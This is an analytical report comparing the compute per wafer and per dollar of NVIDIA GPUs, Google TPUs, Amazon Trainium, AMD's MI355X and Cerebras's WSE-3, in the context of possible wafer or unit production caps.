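NVIDIA's processor dies have been close to the maximum size since 2017, so about the same number fits on a wafer in every generation. The gross-die formula gives 62 to 65 dies per wafer for areas of 800 to 826 mm². The table uses 63 throughout and assumes that two thirds of them, or 42, are sellable, which is about the middle of the 50–85% range that Epoch AI considers typical. The assumed yield affects the absolute figures but not the comparison between generations, as long as it is the same for all of them.

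| Accelerator | Dies per package | 16-bit teraFLOP/s per die | 16-bit petaFLOP/s per wafer | TPP per wafer | 16-bit, relative to an H100 wafer | TPP, relative to an H100 wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 1 | 125 | 5.3 | 84,000 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| A100 | 1 | 312 | 13.1 | 210,000 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| H100 | 1 | 989 | 41.5 | 665,000 | 1 | 1 |
| B200, eight-GPU server | 2 | 1,125 | 47.3 | 756,000 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
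| B200, 72-GPU rack | 2 | 1,250 | 52.5 | 840,000 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| B300, 72-GPU rack | 2 | 1,250 | 52.5 | 1,260,000 | 1.26 | 1.89 |
| Rubin | 2 | 2,000 | 84.0 | 2,940,000 | 2.02 | 4.42 |

At 16 bits, a B200 is 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in the server version and 2.5 times as fast in the rack version. But a B200 uses two dies instead of one, so a wafer of B200s provides only 14% or 26% more computing power than a wafer of H100s. Compute per wafer therefore grew 7% or 12% a year over the roughly two years between the two products.

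Published comparisons with Rubin differ because they use different versions as the baseline. NVIDIA lists Rubin's 4-bit training speed as four times that of the server version, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* lists it as 3.5 times that of the rack version. The rest of this section uses the rack version.

| Period | Years | Per accelerator, 16-bit | Per wafer, 16-bit | Per accelerator, TPP | Per wafer, TPP |
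|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to H100 | 5 | 51% a year | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| H100 to B300 | 3 | 36% | 8% | 56% | 24% |
| H100 to Rubin | 4 | 42% | 19% | 72% | 45% |
| V100 to Rubin | 9 | 47% | 36% | 60% | 48% |

Compute per accelerator and compute per wafer grew together until the H100. Since then, 16-bit compute per accelerator has doubled about every two years, while 16-bit compute per wafer has doubled about every four, down from every 1.7 years between the V100 and the H100. Measured in TPP, growth per wafer slowed much less, from 51% a year to 45%, because Rubin is so much faster at 8 and 4 bits.

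These rates depend on assumptions besides yield, such as Rubin's exact die size. If its dies were at the reticle limit of 858 mm², only about 60 would fit on a wafer, and growth since the H100 would be 17% a year at 16 bits and 43% in TPP.

The choice of dates affects the rates more. According to Epoch AI's sales data, NVIDIA sold only about 6,100 H100s in the third quarter of 2022 and did not sell more than 100,000 in a quarter until the second quarter of 2023. Counting from that quarter would shorten the interval before Rubin to about three and a half years and raise the two rates to 22% and 53%.

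### Different yields for different nodes

TSMC's newest process may produce fewer sellable dies than an older one. To estimate the B200's manufacturing cost, Epoch AI models a die yield of 40–70%, with 60% most likely. The next table uses that range for the B200 and assumes it also holds for Rubin, whose dies are about as large and come from a newer node. For the three older chips, the table uses Epoch AI's general range of 50–85%.

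| Accelerator | Process | Assumed yield | Sellable dies per wafer | 16-bit petaFLOP/s per wafer | TPP per wafer (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 12 nm | 50–85% | 32–54 | 3.9–6.7 | 0.06–0.11 |
| A100 | N7 | 50–85% | 32–54 | 9.8–16.7 | 0.16–0.27 |
| H100 | 4N | 50–85% | 32–54 | 31–53 | 0.50–0.85 |
| B200 | 4NP | 40–70% | 25–44 | 32–55 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Rubin | N3P | 40–70% | 25–44 | 50–88 | 1.8–3.1 |

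The ranges for the H100 and the B200 are almost identical, so a wafer of B200s may not provide more computing power than a wafer of H100s. Rubin is clearly ahead in TPP, but its 16-bit range slightly overlaps the H100's. With the H100's highest yield and Rubin's lowest, 16-bit compute per wafer would have fallen 1% a year since 2022, while the opposite combination would have it growing 30% a year. TPP per wafer would have grown 20% a year in the first case and 58% in the second.

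Such combinations are unlikely, because much of the uncertainty about yield comes from not knowing how much of a die can tolerate defects. That share is probably similar for two large NVIDIA GPUs built from many identical blocks, so an error in estimating it would shift both yields in the same direction and mostly cancel out when the two are compared.

It is more realistic to assume that half of each die's area tolerates defects and that Rubin's process has twice the defect density of the H100's (0.10 per cm² instead of 0.05). The H100's yield would then be 82% and Rubin's 67%. Compute per wafer would have grown 13% a year at 16 bits and 38% a year in TPP, compared with 19% and 45% at equal yields.

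### What 10,000 wafers produce

Suppose a factory starts 10,000 wafers and finishes all of them. Each wafer has 63 gross dies, so together they have 630,000, of which two thirds, or 420,000, are sellable. An H100 package uses one die and a B200 or Rubin package uses two, so these dies are enough for 420,000 H100s or 210,000 of either newer chip. If 98% of the packages pass, that leaves 411,600 H100s or 205,800 of either newer chip. Each B200 does 2.5 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits, so the B200s together do about 515 exaFLOP/s (515,000 petaFLOP/s).

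| From 10,000 wafers | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 411,600 | 205,800 | 205,800 |
| 16-bit exaFLOP/s | 407 | 515 | 823 |
| H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed | 411,600 | 520,000 | 832,000 |
| H100-equivalents by TPP | 411,600 | 520,000 | 1,820,000 |
| Maximum power of the accelerators (megawatts) | 288 | 247 | 370 |

Switching from H100s to B200s halves the number of accelerators, raises total computing power by 26% and lowers total power consumption by 14%. Rubin's gain in computing power requires more electricity. The table assumes 1,800 watts per Rubin, excluding cooling and the rest of the data centre. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubins with NVIDIA's power-management software, so the Rubins from these wafers would fill about five such sites.

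Individual projects need few wafers. NVIDIA is working with the Japanese company Noetra on a national AI data centre with 27,500 Rubins, whose processor dies would take about 1,300 wafers at the yields assumed here.

### Comparison with Epoch AI's parameters

Epoch AI does the same conversion in reverse, from accelerators to wafers. It assumes that the outer 3 mm of the wafer is empty, which lowers the formula's count of H100-sized dies from 63 to 60. A regular grid holds 67. The die count is therefore uncertain by about 5% in either direction, which is small compared with the uncertainty in yield.

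The midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for the H100 are a die yield of 67.5% and a packaging yield of 97%. At 63 gross dies per wafer, 10,000 wafers would produce about 412,000 H100s, almost the same number as in the example.

For the B200, however, Epoch AI's cost estimate uses a packaging yield of 65–95%, below the 98% assumed above. With a die yield of 60% and a packaging yield of 80%, the middle of that range, 10,000 wafers would produce about 151,000 B200s, 27% fewer than in the example. These would be equivalent to 382,000 H100s at 16 bits. At these yields, the switch from the H100 to the B200 would have reduced compute per wafer by 7%.

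This may describe the early months of B200 production fairly well. TSMC's packaging yields later improved, and at 95% the same wafers would produce about 180,000 B200s, equivalent to 454,000 H100s. A wafer of B200s would then provide 10% more compute than a wafer of H100s. The most favourable yields in Epoch AI's cost estimate, 70% and 95%, give 209,000 B200s, so the example's 205,800 is close to the best case.

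Epoch AI's estimates add up to about 3.8 million wafers made worldwide on 3 nm and 5 nm processes in 2025, and it attributes 7.4% of them, or about 283,000, to NVIDIA's accelerators. The 10,000 wafers in the example are therefore roughly 3.5% of what NVIDIA used for accelerators that year.

The cost estimate spreads packaging costs over 4.5 to 5.0 million Blackwell accelerators, a figure that probably refers to 2025. These accelerators contain 9 to 10 million dies. NVIDIA also made older Hopper chips that year, including most of the roughly 700,000 H200s it had in stock at the end of the year. Adding about a million dies for Hopper gives 35 to 39 dies per wafer that ended up in finished accelerators, compared with 41 in the example.

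Epoch AI calculated the number of wafers from the number of accelerators, so dividing one by the other mostly returns its own assumptions and does not test its yields against the factory's actual results. The comparison does suggest that the average yield in Epoch AI's model is about 5–15% lower than in the example.

### Silicon outside the processor dies

Compute per wafer is calculated using only the wafers that carry processor dies, but an accelerator contains other silicon too. Of the 12 chips that NVIDIA counts in a Rubin, two are processor dies, eight are memory stacks, and the other two are dies that probably move data in and out of the package. If those last two added 10% to the silicon that each Rubin needs from advanced wafers, compute per wafer would be 9% lower, and 16-bit compute per wafer would have grown by 16% a year since the H100 instead of 19%.

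The rest of the rack also uses silicon. By NVIDIA's count, a 72-GPU Rubin rack contains 1,296 NVIDIA and memory chips, and only 144 of them, or 11%, are Rubin processor dies. The others include ordinary processors and networking chips.

Other companies make the memory on separate wafers, and each accelerator now needs more of it. The Rubins from 10,000 processor wafers, with 288 gigabytes each, would carry about 59 petabytes of high-bandwidth memory. The H100s from the same number of wafers, with 80 gigabytes each, would carry about 33 petabytes.

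The number of B200s that each H200 displaces depends on whether memory or processor wafers are scarce. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates what the United States would lose if NVIDIA made H200s for China while memory was scarce. An H200 uses six memory stacks and a B200 uses eight, so each H200 would displace 0.75 B200s. At 8-bit precision, the lost computing power would be 1.7 times that of the H200. If processor wafers were scarce instead, each H200 would displace only half a B200, because it uses one die rather than two, and the loss would be 1.14 times the H200's computing power.

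Memory and packaging have recently limited production more than processor wafers have. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory became the bottleneck later in 2025. During these shortages, extra processor wafers don't lead to more finished accelerators. Epoch AI expects advanced wafers to become a more serious constraint as Rubin and other new chips move to 3 nm processes.

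Packaging uses separate wafers, because TSMC assembles the dies and memory on 300 mm wafers before cutting the packages apart. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA used about 377,000 packaging wafers in 2025, a third more than the 283,000 processor wafers implied by its share. A wafer count that did not specify the type could therefore include both and be more than double the processor wafer count for the same production.

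### Wafers from different nodes

A 4N wafer and an N3P wafer also count as the same unit in the growth rates, although the N3P wafer holds about twice as many transistors per mm². A factory can shift some of its capacity from one to the other. IFP reports that TSMC's advanced nodes share 85–90% of their tools and that it regularly moves capacity from its 5 nm family to 3 nm.

Comparing the H100 with the B300 avoids this problem, because both chips use processes from the 5 nm family. In the three years between them, compute per wafer grew only 8% a year at 16 bits, but 24% a year in TPP. The extra TPP came with the B300. According to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's Christmas Present*, NVIDIA made a modified die for it on the B200's 4NP process, and part of the gain came from raising the power limit by 200 watts.

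Moving to N3P then raised 16-bit compute per wafer by 60% and TPP by a factor of 2.3, though some of that gain came from design changes and higher power. A wafer cap that allowed factories to switch nodes would also have permitted these gains.

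## Custom chips, chiplets and wafer-scale processors compared with GPUs

NVIDIA builds each GPU from one or two processor dies near the reticle limit, so its wafers and packages are easy to compare across generations. Google and Amazon instead design custom accelerators for their own data centres, AMD assembles one GPU from ten dies, and Cerebras turns most of a wafer into a single processor. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) cites a forecast that shipments of custom accelerators will grow 44.6% in 2026, compared with 16.1% for GPUs, so a cap designed around NVIDIA's products would fit the market less well every year.

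### What a TPU leaves out

Almost all of a TPU's peak speed comes from a few very large matrix units. Each is a systolic array, a square grid of multiply-add circuits that pass numbers to their neighbours. In a 128×128 array, 128 new numbers enter along one edge every clock cycle, and each takes part in 128 multiply-adds as it crosses the grid. The array therefore does 16,384 multiply-adds per cycle, compared with 64 for one V100 Tensor Core. As with Tensor Cores, a larger array does more arithmetic per input, but small matrices leave much of the grid idle. For example, a 128×128 matrix fills only a quarter of a 256×256 array.

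Large arrays also need little control circuitry. TPU v2, Google's first TPU for training, has just two cores (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*). Each core fetches one 322-bit instruction at a time, and that instruction can direct a whole array. The V100 GPU has 80 blocks, each of which schedules its own instructions and performs only 512 multiply-adds per cycle.

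TPUs also do without conventional caches. The compiler (the software that translates a program into the chip's instructions) plans in advance which data to move close to the arithmetic units, so a TPU doesn't need the circuits that a GPU uses to manage this while a program is running. Google can change the instruction format with every generation because a new TPU doesn't need to run programs compiled for an old one. TPUs also lack the 64-bit matrix arithmetic that NVIDIA's GPUs offer to scientists.

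TPUs use some of the saved area for vector units, which handle a model's calculations other than matrix arithmetic. They also have SparseCores, small processors for irregular memory access. These typically take up about 5% of the die. Each TPU also contains its own network router, while NVIDIA's racks use separate switch chips.

### Growth from TPU v2 to Ironwood

The speeds and array sizes below come from Jouppi and colleagues. The clock speed follows from dividing one by the other.

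| TPU | Year | Matrix arrays | 16-bit dense (teraFLOP/s) | TPP | Implied clock (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 2017 | 2 of 128×128 | 46 | 736 | 0.70 |
| v3 | 2018 | 4 of 128×128 | 123 | 1,968 | 0.94 |
| v4 | 2021 | 8 of 128×128 | 275 | 4,400 | 1.05 |
| v5p | 2023 | 8 of 128×128 | 459 | 7,344 | 1.75 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 4 of 256×256 (512×512 at 8 bits) | 2,307 | 36,912 | 2.20 |

We can estimate Ironwood's clock speed from its 8-bit throughput of 4,614 teraFLOP/s. At 16 bits, four 256×256 arrays would need to run at an implausible 4.4 GHz if each position in an array did one multiply-add per cycle, so each position probably does two.

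Google reports a 3,600-fold rise in the peak speed of a whole TPU supercomputer from TPU v2 to Ironwood. A factor of 36 comes from connecting more TPUs (9,216 instead of 256), and a factor of 2 comes from comparing Ironwood's 8-bit speed with TPU v2's 16-bit speed. The remaining factor of 50 is the gain per TPU at equal precision, or 63% a year. Each Ironwood TPU uses 3.4 times as much power as a TPU v2.

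NVIDIA's 16-bit speed per accelerator grew 45% a year over the same period, from the V100 to the B300. The TPU's speed grew faster almost entirely because its clock speed rose more. Ironwood does 16 times as much arithmetic per cycle as TPU v2, and the B200, a close relative of the B300, does 15 times as much as the V100. The TPU's clock speed tripled, while NVIDIA's rose by about a third. Google started at less than half of the V100's clock speed and has now caught up with NVIDIA, so it can't repeat most of that gain.

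Google doubled the peak speed of one TPU through design alone. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, report that Trillium, the inference-focused TPU between v5p and Ironwood, has twice the v5p's peak speed on the same N5 node with a similar silicon area. Google did this by enlarging the arrays. NVIDIA raised arithmetic per die per cycle by only 12% from the H100 to the B200, which also share a node family. However, the v5p had less than half the H100's speed, so the doubling only brought Google close to the H100, two years later. According to Patel and colleagues, Google had put reliability ahead of speed, and its older recommendation models needed little arithmetic per byte of data.

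Ironwood also needs less spare hardware to handle defects in its matrix units. Google added a spare row to the array, so the unit can still work if one row is faulty. One extra row in 256 adds about 0.4% to the array's area. The H100 leaves 8% of its blocks unused, though these protect against more faults and cover more than the matrix units.

Ironwood is the first TPU with two compute dies. ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) explains that using two dies freed Google from the reticle limit. The dies have separate memory, and SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* notes that software frameworks treat each chip as two devices. A law that counted devices as software does would count an Ironwood as two and a B200, which also has two dies, as one. NVIDIA has switched between counting dies and counting packages, which also affects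 its sales figures. Epoch AI found that when the company's chief executive spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, he meant dies, or 3 million packages.

### Amazon's Trainium

Trainium follows the same approach as the TPU on a smaller scale. Trainium2 has eight cores, each with a 128×128 systolic array and software-managed on-chip memory. Amazon rates it at 667 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, for a TPP of about 10,700. Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, is hardly faster at 16 bits (671 teraFLOP/s) but reaches 2,517 teraFLOP/s at 8 bits, for a TPP of about 20,100, nearly double that of Trainium2.

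A unit cap would count a Trainium2 the same as a Rubin, which has 13 times its TPP. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. If Amazon had to fit them into a quota, it would have a strong reason to replace them with fewer, larger accelerators.

### AMD: one accelerator from ten dies

AMD's MI355X, launched in 2025, matches the B200's 16-bit speed of about 2.5 petaFLOP/s. It has eight small compute dies from TSMC's N3P process, stacked on two large base dies from the older N6 process. The base dies hold a shared cache, the memory controllers and the links to other chips. These parts gain less from a newer node than arithmetic circuits do, so AMD can make them on cheaper wafers.

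Small dies waste much less silicon. AMD's earlier compute dies measured about 115 mm², so it is reasonable to assume 100–130 mm² for the MI355X. At a defect density of 0.10 per cm², and if half of each die can tolerate defects, about 85% of the wafer's area ends up in sellable dies, compared with 48% for H100-sized dies. AMD loses some of this advantage in packaging. The MI355X has ten dies and eight memory stacks. If each of these 18 parts attached successfully 99.5% of the time, 91% of packages would work, compared with 95% for Rubin's ten main parts.

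The wafer count depends heavily on whether it includes N6 wafers. Each base die carries four compute dies, so it must measure at least 400 mm², and the reticle limit keeps it below 858 mm². Before packaging losses, 100,000 MI355Xs would need 1,300–1,800 N3P wafers and another 1,700–5,200 N6 wafers. A cap on 3 nm and 5 nm wafers would miss at least half of the wafers in most of this range. A cap that counted every wafer equally would discourage AMD from using the older N6 process.

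Counting dies works no better. The MI355X has ten and the B200 has two, for the same 16-bit speed.

The MI355X has a TPP of about 60,400 and the B200 40,000, although their speeds at 16, 8 and 4 bits are nearly identical. The gap arises because TPP uses the format with the highest result, which for the MI355X is 6-bit. The MI355X runs as fast at 6 bits as at 4, about 10.1 petaFLOP/s, while the B200 runs no faster at 6 bits than at 8. A third of the MI355X's score therefore depends on a format that a given developer may never use.

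### Cerebras: one processor from a whole wafer

Cerebras's WSE-3 measures 46,225 mm², 54 times the reticle limit. The factory prints the same pattern repeatedly across the wafer, as it would for ordinary dies, but adds wiring across the gaps where it would normally cut the dies apart. At a defect density of 0.10 per cm², a processor this large has about 46 defects. It still works because it has roughly 900,000 tiny cores and some spares, and the wiring can bypass a broken core. Each wafer makes one processor, which covers 65% of the wafer's area.

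The WSE-3's speed is harder to establish. Cerebras advertises 125 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits. Each core can do eight 16-bit multiply-adds per cycle, so if the chip runs at the previous model's 1.1 GHz, its 900,000 cores would reach about 16 petaFLOP/s. The advertised figure is about eight times as high, probably because it counts operations the chip skips when a value is zero. One WSE-3 matches 16 H100s by the lower figure and 126 by the higher one, so an inspector would need a dense rating from Cerebras, which excludes skipped operations, before applying a compute cap.

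A company trying to get the most peak performance out of its quota would want wafer-scale processors under a unit cap but avoid them under a wafer cap. Under a unit cap, one WSE-3 takes the place of one Rubin and provides about four times its dense 16-bit speed. Under a wafer cap, one WSE-3 takes the place of about 21 Rubins, which together are five times as fast as the WSE-3.

The WSE-3's dense speed per wafer is low because Cerebras uses part of the silicon for memory. The wafer holds 44 gigabytes, with a bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second, about a thousand times Rubin's. It needs fewer than one operation per byte read from memory to reach its dense peak, while an H100 needs 295 at 16 bits. If a model is small enough to fit, the wafer can generate text for a single user without waiting for memory, so peak speed greatly understates its value for that task. The WSE-3 also has no HBM in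 its package, so a rule that identified AI accelerators by their HBM would not cover it.

Even surveys that collect such specifications have no common unit. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) classes Ironwood as a chip, the MI355X as a card, and the CS-3, the machine built around the WSE-3, as a system.

### Compute per wafer compared

Google and Amazon don't publish die sizes, so the compute per wafer of their chips can only be estimated as a range. *With "Ironwood" TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (The Next Platform, 2025) estimates from a photograph that Ironwood's two compute dies together are slightly larger than the reticle limit, or about 430 mm² each. The memory layout suggests an upper bound of about 730 mm² per die. Four memory stacks line each side of the package, two beside each die, and Epoch AI assumes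 that a stack is 11 mm wide. The side of the die next to the memory would then be 22 mm long, and the reticle limit restricts the other side to 33 mm.

For every design except the WSE-3, the table assumes 0.10 defects per cm², half of which fall where the die can tolerate them. This gives a yield of two thirds for an H100-sized die, as in the earlier comparison of NVIDIA's generations, and a higher yield for smaller dies.

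| Accelerator | Process of compute dies | Compute dies | Area per die (mm²) | 16-bit petaFLOP/s per wafer | TPP per wafer (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200, 72-GPU rack | 4NP | 2 | 800–858 | 53 | 0.84 |
| Rubin | N3P | 2 | 800–858 (assumed) | 84 | 2.9 |
| Ironwood | 3 nm or 5 nm class | 2 | 430–730 (estimated) | 58–123 | 0.9–2.0 |
| TPU 8i | N3 or 2 nm | 2 (assumed) | 430–730 (assumed) | 63–135 | 1.0–2.2 |
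| Trainium2 | 5 nm class | 2 | 430–858 (assumed) | 13–36 | 0.2–0.6 |
| Trainium3 | 3 nm class | 2 (assumed) | 430–858 (assumed) | 13–36 | 0.4–1.1 |
| MI355X, N3P wafers only | N3P | 8 | 100–130 (assumed) | 143–192 | 3.4–4.6 |
| MI355X, including N6 wafers | N3P | 8 | 100–130 (assumed) | 36–83 | 0.9–2.0 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 5 nm class | 1 | 46,225 | 16 (125 as advertised) | 0.25 (2.0 as advertised) |

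TPU 8i is the newest TPU in the table. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that its production shipments had begun by September 2026, while Ironwood was shipping in high volume. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* lists a 4-bit speed of 10.1 petaFLOP/s for TPU 8i, and the 16-bit figure assumes a quarter of that. Tom's Hardware gives the manufacturing process as the N3 family, but heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026) gives it as 2 nm.

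At 16 bits, a wafer of Ironwoods probably provides more computing power than a wafer of B200s, and it does if Ironwood's dies are smaller than about 780 mm². But that may only be because Ironwood is made on a newer node. If Google makes it on a 3 nm process, Rubin is the fairer comparison, and a wafer of Ironwoods provides more 16-bit computing power than a wafer of Rubins only if Ironwood's dies are smaller than about 570 mm². A wafer of Rubins provides more TPP across the whole range of possible Ironwood die sizes, because Rubin is faster at 8 and 4 bits. A wafer of either Trainium generation provides less 16-bit computing power than a wafer of H100s, even if Trainium's dies are only half the size of the reticle limit. So the evidence doesn't show that custom chips in general provide more computing power per wafer than GPUs.

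The comparison also favours designs that move functions off the compute dies. AMD does this the most, and its lead disappears once its N6 wafers are counted. The table also leaves out Ironwood's separate input/output dies and those that Rubin probably has.

The ranking could change if chips were compared by sustained speed instead of peak speed. Patel and colleagues report that in tests designed to maximize throughput, NVIDIA's Hopper chips reached about 80% of their rated peak and Blackwell somewhere in the 70s, because the chips couldn't draw enough power to hold the clock speeds that the ratings assume. If a B200 sustains 75% of its peak, an Ironwood has to sustain 81% of its own to match it. Patel and colleagues believe that TPUs can use more of their peak in training. In inference, however, SemiAnalysis later measured lower throughput for Ironwood than for NVIDIA's chips across much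 of the range it tested.

In those tests Ironwood still produced tokens at about 19% lower cost than the B200, because it costs less per hour. Part of the saving comes from Broadcom earning a lower profit margin on a TPU than NVIDIA earns on a GPU. A lower margin makes an accelerator cheaper without getting more computing power out of the wafer.

Peak speed per wafer also depends on what the chip is designed to do. Google made two versions of its eighth-generation TPU, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. The 8t is 25% faster at 4 bits, yet ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes it as the smaller chip. The 8i has three times as much on-chip memory, which helps it serve users quickly but doesn't increase its peak speed.

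### What a count of TPUs missed in three months

Computing power per chip can jump when a company changes products, as it did when computing power per TPU rose 21% between the second and third quarters of 2026. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You, 2026) puts the third quarter's shipments at roughly 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100-equivalents. Given the doubling and the 21% rise, the second quarter's shipments came to about 485,000 TPUs, or 1 million H100-equivalents.

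Epoch AI's 8-bit conversion counts an Ironwood as 2.3 H100s and a Trillium as 0.9. The average TPU shipped was equivalent to about 2.1 H100s in the second quarter and 2.5 in the third. If Broadcom shipped only these two models in the second quarter, about four fifths of the chips were Ironwoods. The third-quarter average is slightly above Ironwood's 2.3, either because of rounding or because the shipments included some TPU 8i chips.

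A quota fixed at the second quarter's 485,000 units would still have allowed this change of models. The 21% jump would compound to 116% over four quarters, but it ends once the newer model has replaced the older one. Over the eight years from TPU v2 to Ironwood, growth averaged 63% a year.

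## Compute per dollar: wafer prices and accelerator prices

Without a production cap, the growth of AI computing depends on how much companies spend and how much compute each dollar buys. Compute per dollar can be measured in three ways. Compute per wafer dollar divides the computing power from one wafer by what TSMC charges for that wafer. Compute per manufacturing dollar divides an accelerator's computing power by the cost of its silicon, memory, packaging and other parts. Compute per buyer's dollar uses the price the customer pays instead. The three measures grow at different rates, and for a B200 they come to roughly 48, 6 and 1 TPP per dollar.

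### Wafer prices from N7 to N2

TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, so all public figures are estimates or leaks. Epoch AI estimates how many wafers TSMC ships by dividing TSMC's reported revenue for each node by an assumed price, and gives a 90% range for each price.

| Process | Accelerators | Epoch AI's median | Epoch AI's range | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | A100 | – | – | $10,000 (assumed here) |
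| 5 nm | H100, B200, B300 | $17,500 | $16,000–19,000 | – |
| 4 nm | See below | $18,500 | $16,000–20,000 | – |
| 3 nm | Rubin | $20,000 | $17,000–22,000 | $20,000, or $25,000–27,000 |
| N2 (2 nm) | – | – | – | About $30,000 |
| A16 (after N2) | – | – | – | $45,000 (rumoured) |

Epoch AI prices the wafers for NVIDIA's 4N and 4NP chips at the 5 nm rate.

The 3 nm price is the most disputed. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites one report of around $20,000 and another, from supply-chain sources, of $25,000 to $27,000. Both are compatible with an N2 price of $30,000, which is 50% above the lower price and 10–20% above the higher one. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* gives the same N2 price and is the source of the A16 rumour.

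SemiAnalysis's wafer counts add up to about 1.19 million 3 nm wafers in 2025, when TSMC's 3 nm wafer revenue was $25.6 billion. That is an average of $21,600 per wafer, closer to the lower reported price. New orders may still cost more than this average, because it includes customers with older contracts.

Prices are now rising on every advanced node. Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* puts the increases at 5–10% in the second half of 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans Up to 10% Price Hikes in 2027* (2026) instead describes a plan to raise prices 5–10% in 2027, with a further 10–15% on high-performance computing orders that exceed a customer's original commitment. The latest report, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026), says chip designers are preparing for increases of 10% to more than 20% in 2027, though this covers other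 manufacturers as well as TSMC. Wafers from TSMC's Arizona factory cost an additional 5–20%, according to AMD.

### Have dearer wafers cancelled the gains?

The next table divides each chip's compute per wafer by the wafer price, assuming 42 sellable dies per wafer for every chip. Rubin has three rows, one at the lower 3 nm price, one at the midpoint of the higher price range, and one at that midpoint after a 20% rise.

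| Accelerator | Wafer price | 16-bit teraFLOP/s per wafer dollar | TPP per wafer dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $10,000 (assumed) | 1.3 | 21 |
| H100 | $17,500 | 2.4 | 38 |
| B200, 72-GPU rack | $17,500 | 3.0 | 48 |
| Rubin | $20,000 | 4.2 | 147 |
| Rubin | $26,000 | 3.2 | 113 |
| Rubin | $31,200 | 2.7 | 94 |

Higher wafer prices have slowed the growth in compute per dollar but not stopped it. From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit compute per wafer grew 19% a year. Per dollar spent on wafers, it grew 15% a year if a 3 nm wafer costs $20,000, 8% if it costs $26,000 and 3% if it costs $31,200. TPP grew 45% a year per wafer, and 40%, 31% and 25% a year per wafer dollar at the same three prices.

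A Rubin wafer would provide less 16-bit compute per dollar than an H100 wafer only if a 3 nm wafer cost more than about $35,400, and less TPP per dollar only if it cost more than about $77,000. Rubin's advantage over the B200 is much smaller. At $26,000 per 3 nm wafer, it provides only 8% more 16-bit compute per wafer dollar.

The A100's figure depends on the assumed N7 price, but an N7 wafer would have to cost less than about $5,500 for the A100 to provide more compute per dollar than the H100. The H100's figure uses a recent wafer price, and TSMC may have charged less in 2022. If an H100 wafer cost $16,000, growth in compute per dollar from the H100 to Rubin, assuming a $20,000 Rubin wafer, would be 13% a year at 16 bits instead of 15%.

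### Why the wafer price barely affects the accelerator price

The processor dies are one of the cheaper parts of an accelerator. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer of B200 dies costs $17,000. At a die yield of 60%, the wafer provides 38 sellable dies at about $450 each, or $900 for the two in a B200. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the whole module at $6,400, including $2,900 for memory and $1,100 for packaging. The rest is mainly other components, plus the dies and memory lost in failed packages.

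A 10% rise in the wafer price would therefore add about $90, or 1.4%, to the cost of making a B200. Epoch AI estimates a gross margin of around 80% on the chip, so manufacturing is about a fifth of the price. This implies a price of about $32,000, and the extra $90 is 0.3% of that.

The B200 is typical in this respect. Epoch AI estimated the component costs of all accelerators that NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon produced each quarter.

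| Component | Share of cost, first quarter of 2024 | Share of cost, fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 52% | 63% |
| Processor dies | 14% | 13% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other components | 15% | 10% |

If all the cost estimates were off in the least favourable directions, memory's share for late 2025 could be anywhere from 54% to 73% and the processor dies' share from 9% to 19%, so memory would still cost far more. Memory's share is higher than in the B200 partly because the B300, which had become NVIDIA's main product, carries 288 gigabytes instead of 192.

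Total component spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Spending on processor wafers was $7 billion in 2025. Buyers spent about $196 billion on accelerators that year, according to Epoch AI's price data, so processor wafers came to less than 4% of that amount.

Compute per manufacturing dollar has grown more slowly than compute per wafer dollar because of the cost of memory. Epoch AI puts the manufacturing cost of an H200 at $3,480. An H100 has the same processor die but 61 gigabytes less memory, so at $15 per gigabyte it would cost roughly $2,600 to make. The B200 provides about 6.3 TPP per manufacturing dollar, barely more than the H100's 6.1.

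Rubin's result depends mostly on the price of HBM4. In *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, Zafar (2026) reports that the investment bank Bernstein expects HBM4 to cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027, about three times the $16.60 that it thinks earlier estimates assumed. For a Rubin with 288 gigabytes, the difference is about $10,500. The chip's two processor dies cost about $950 at $20,000 per wafer, so a 20% rise in the wafer price would add only $190.

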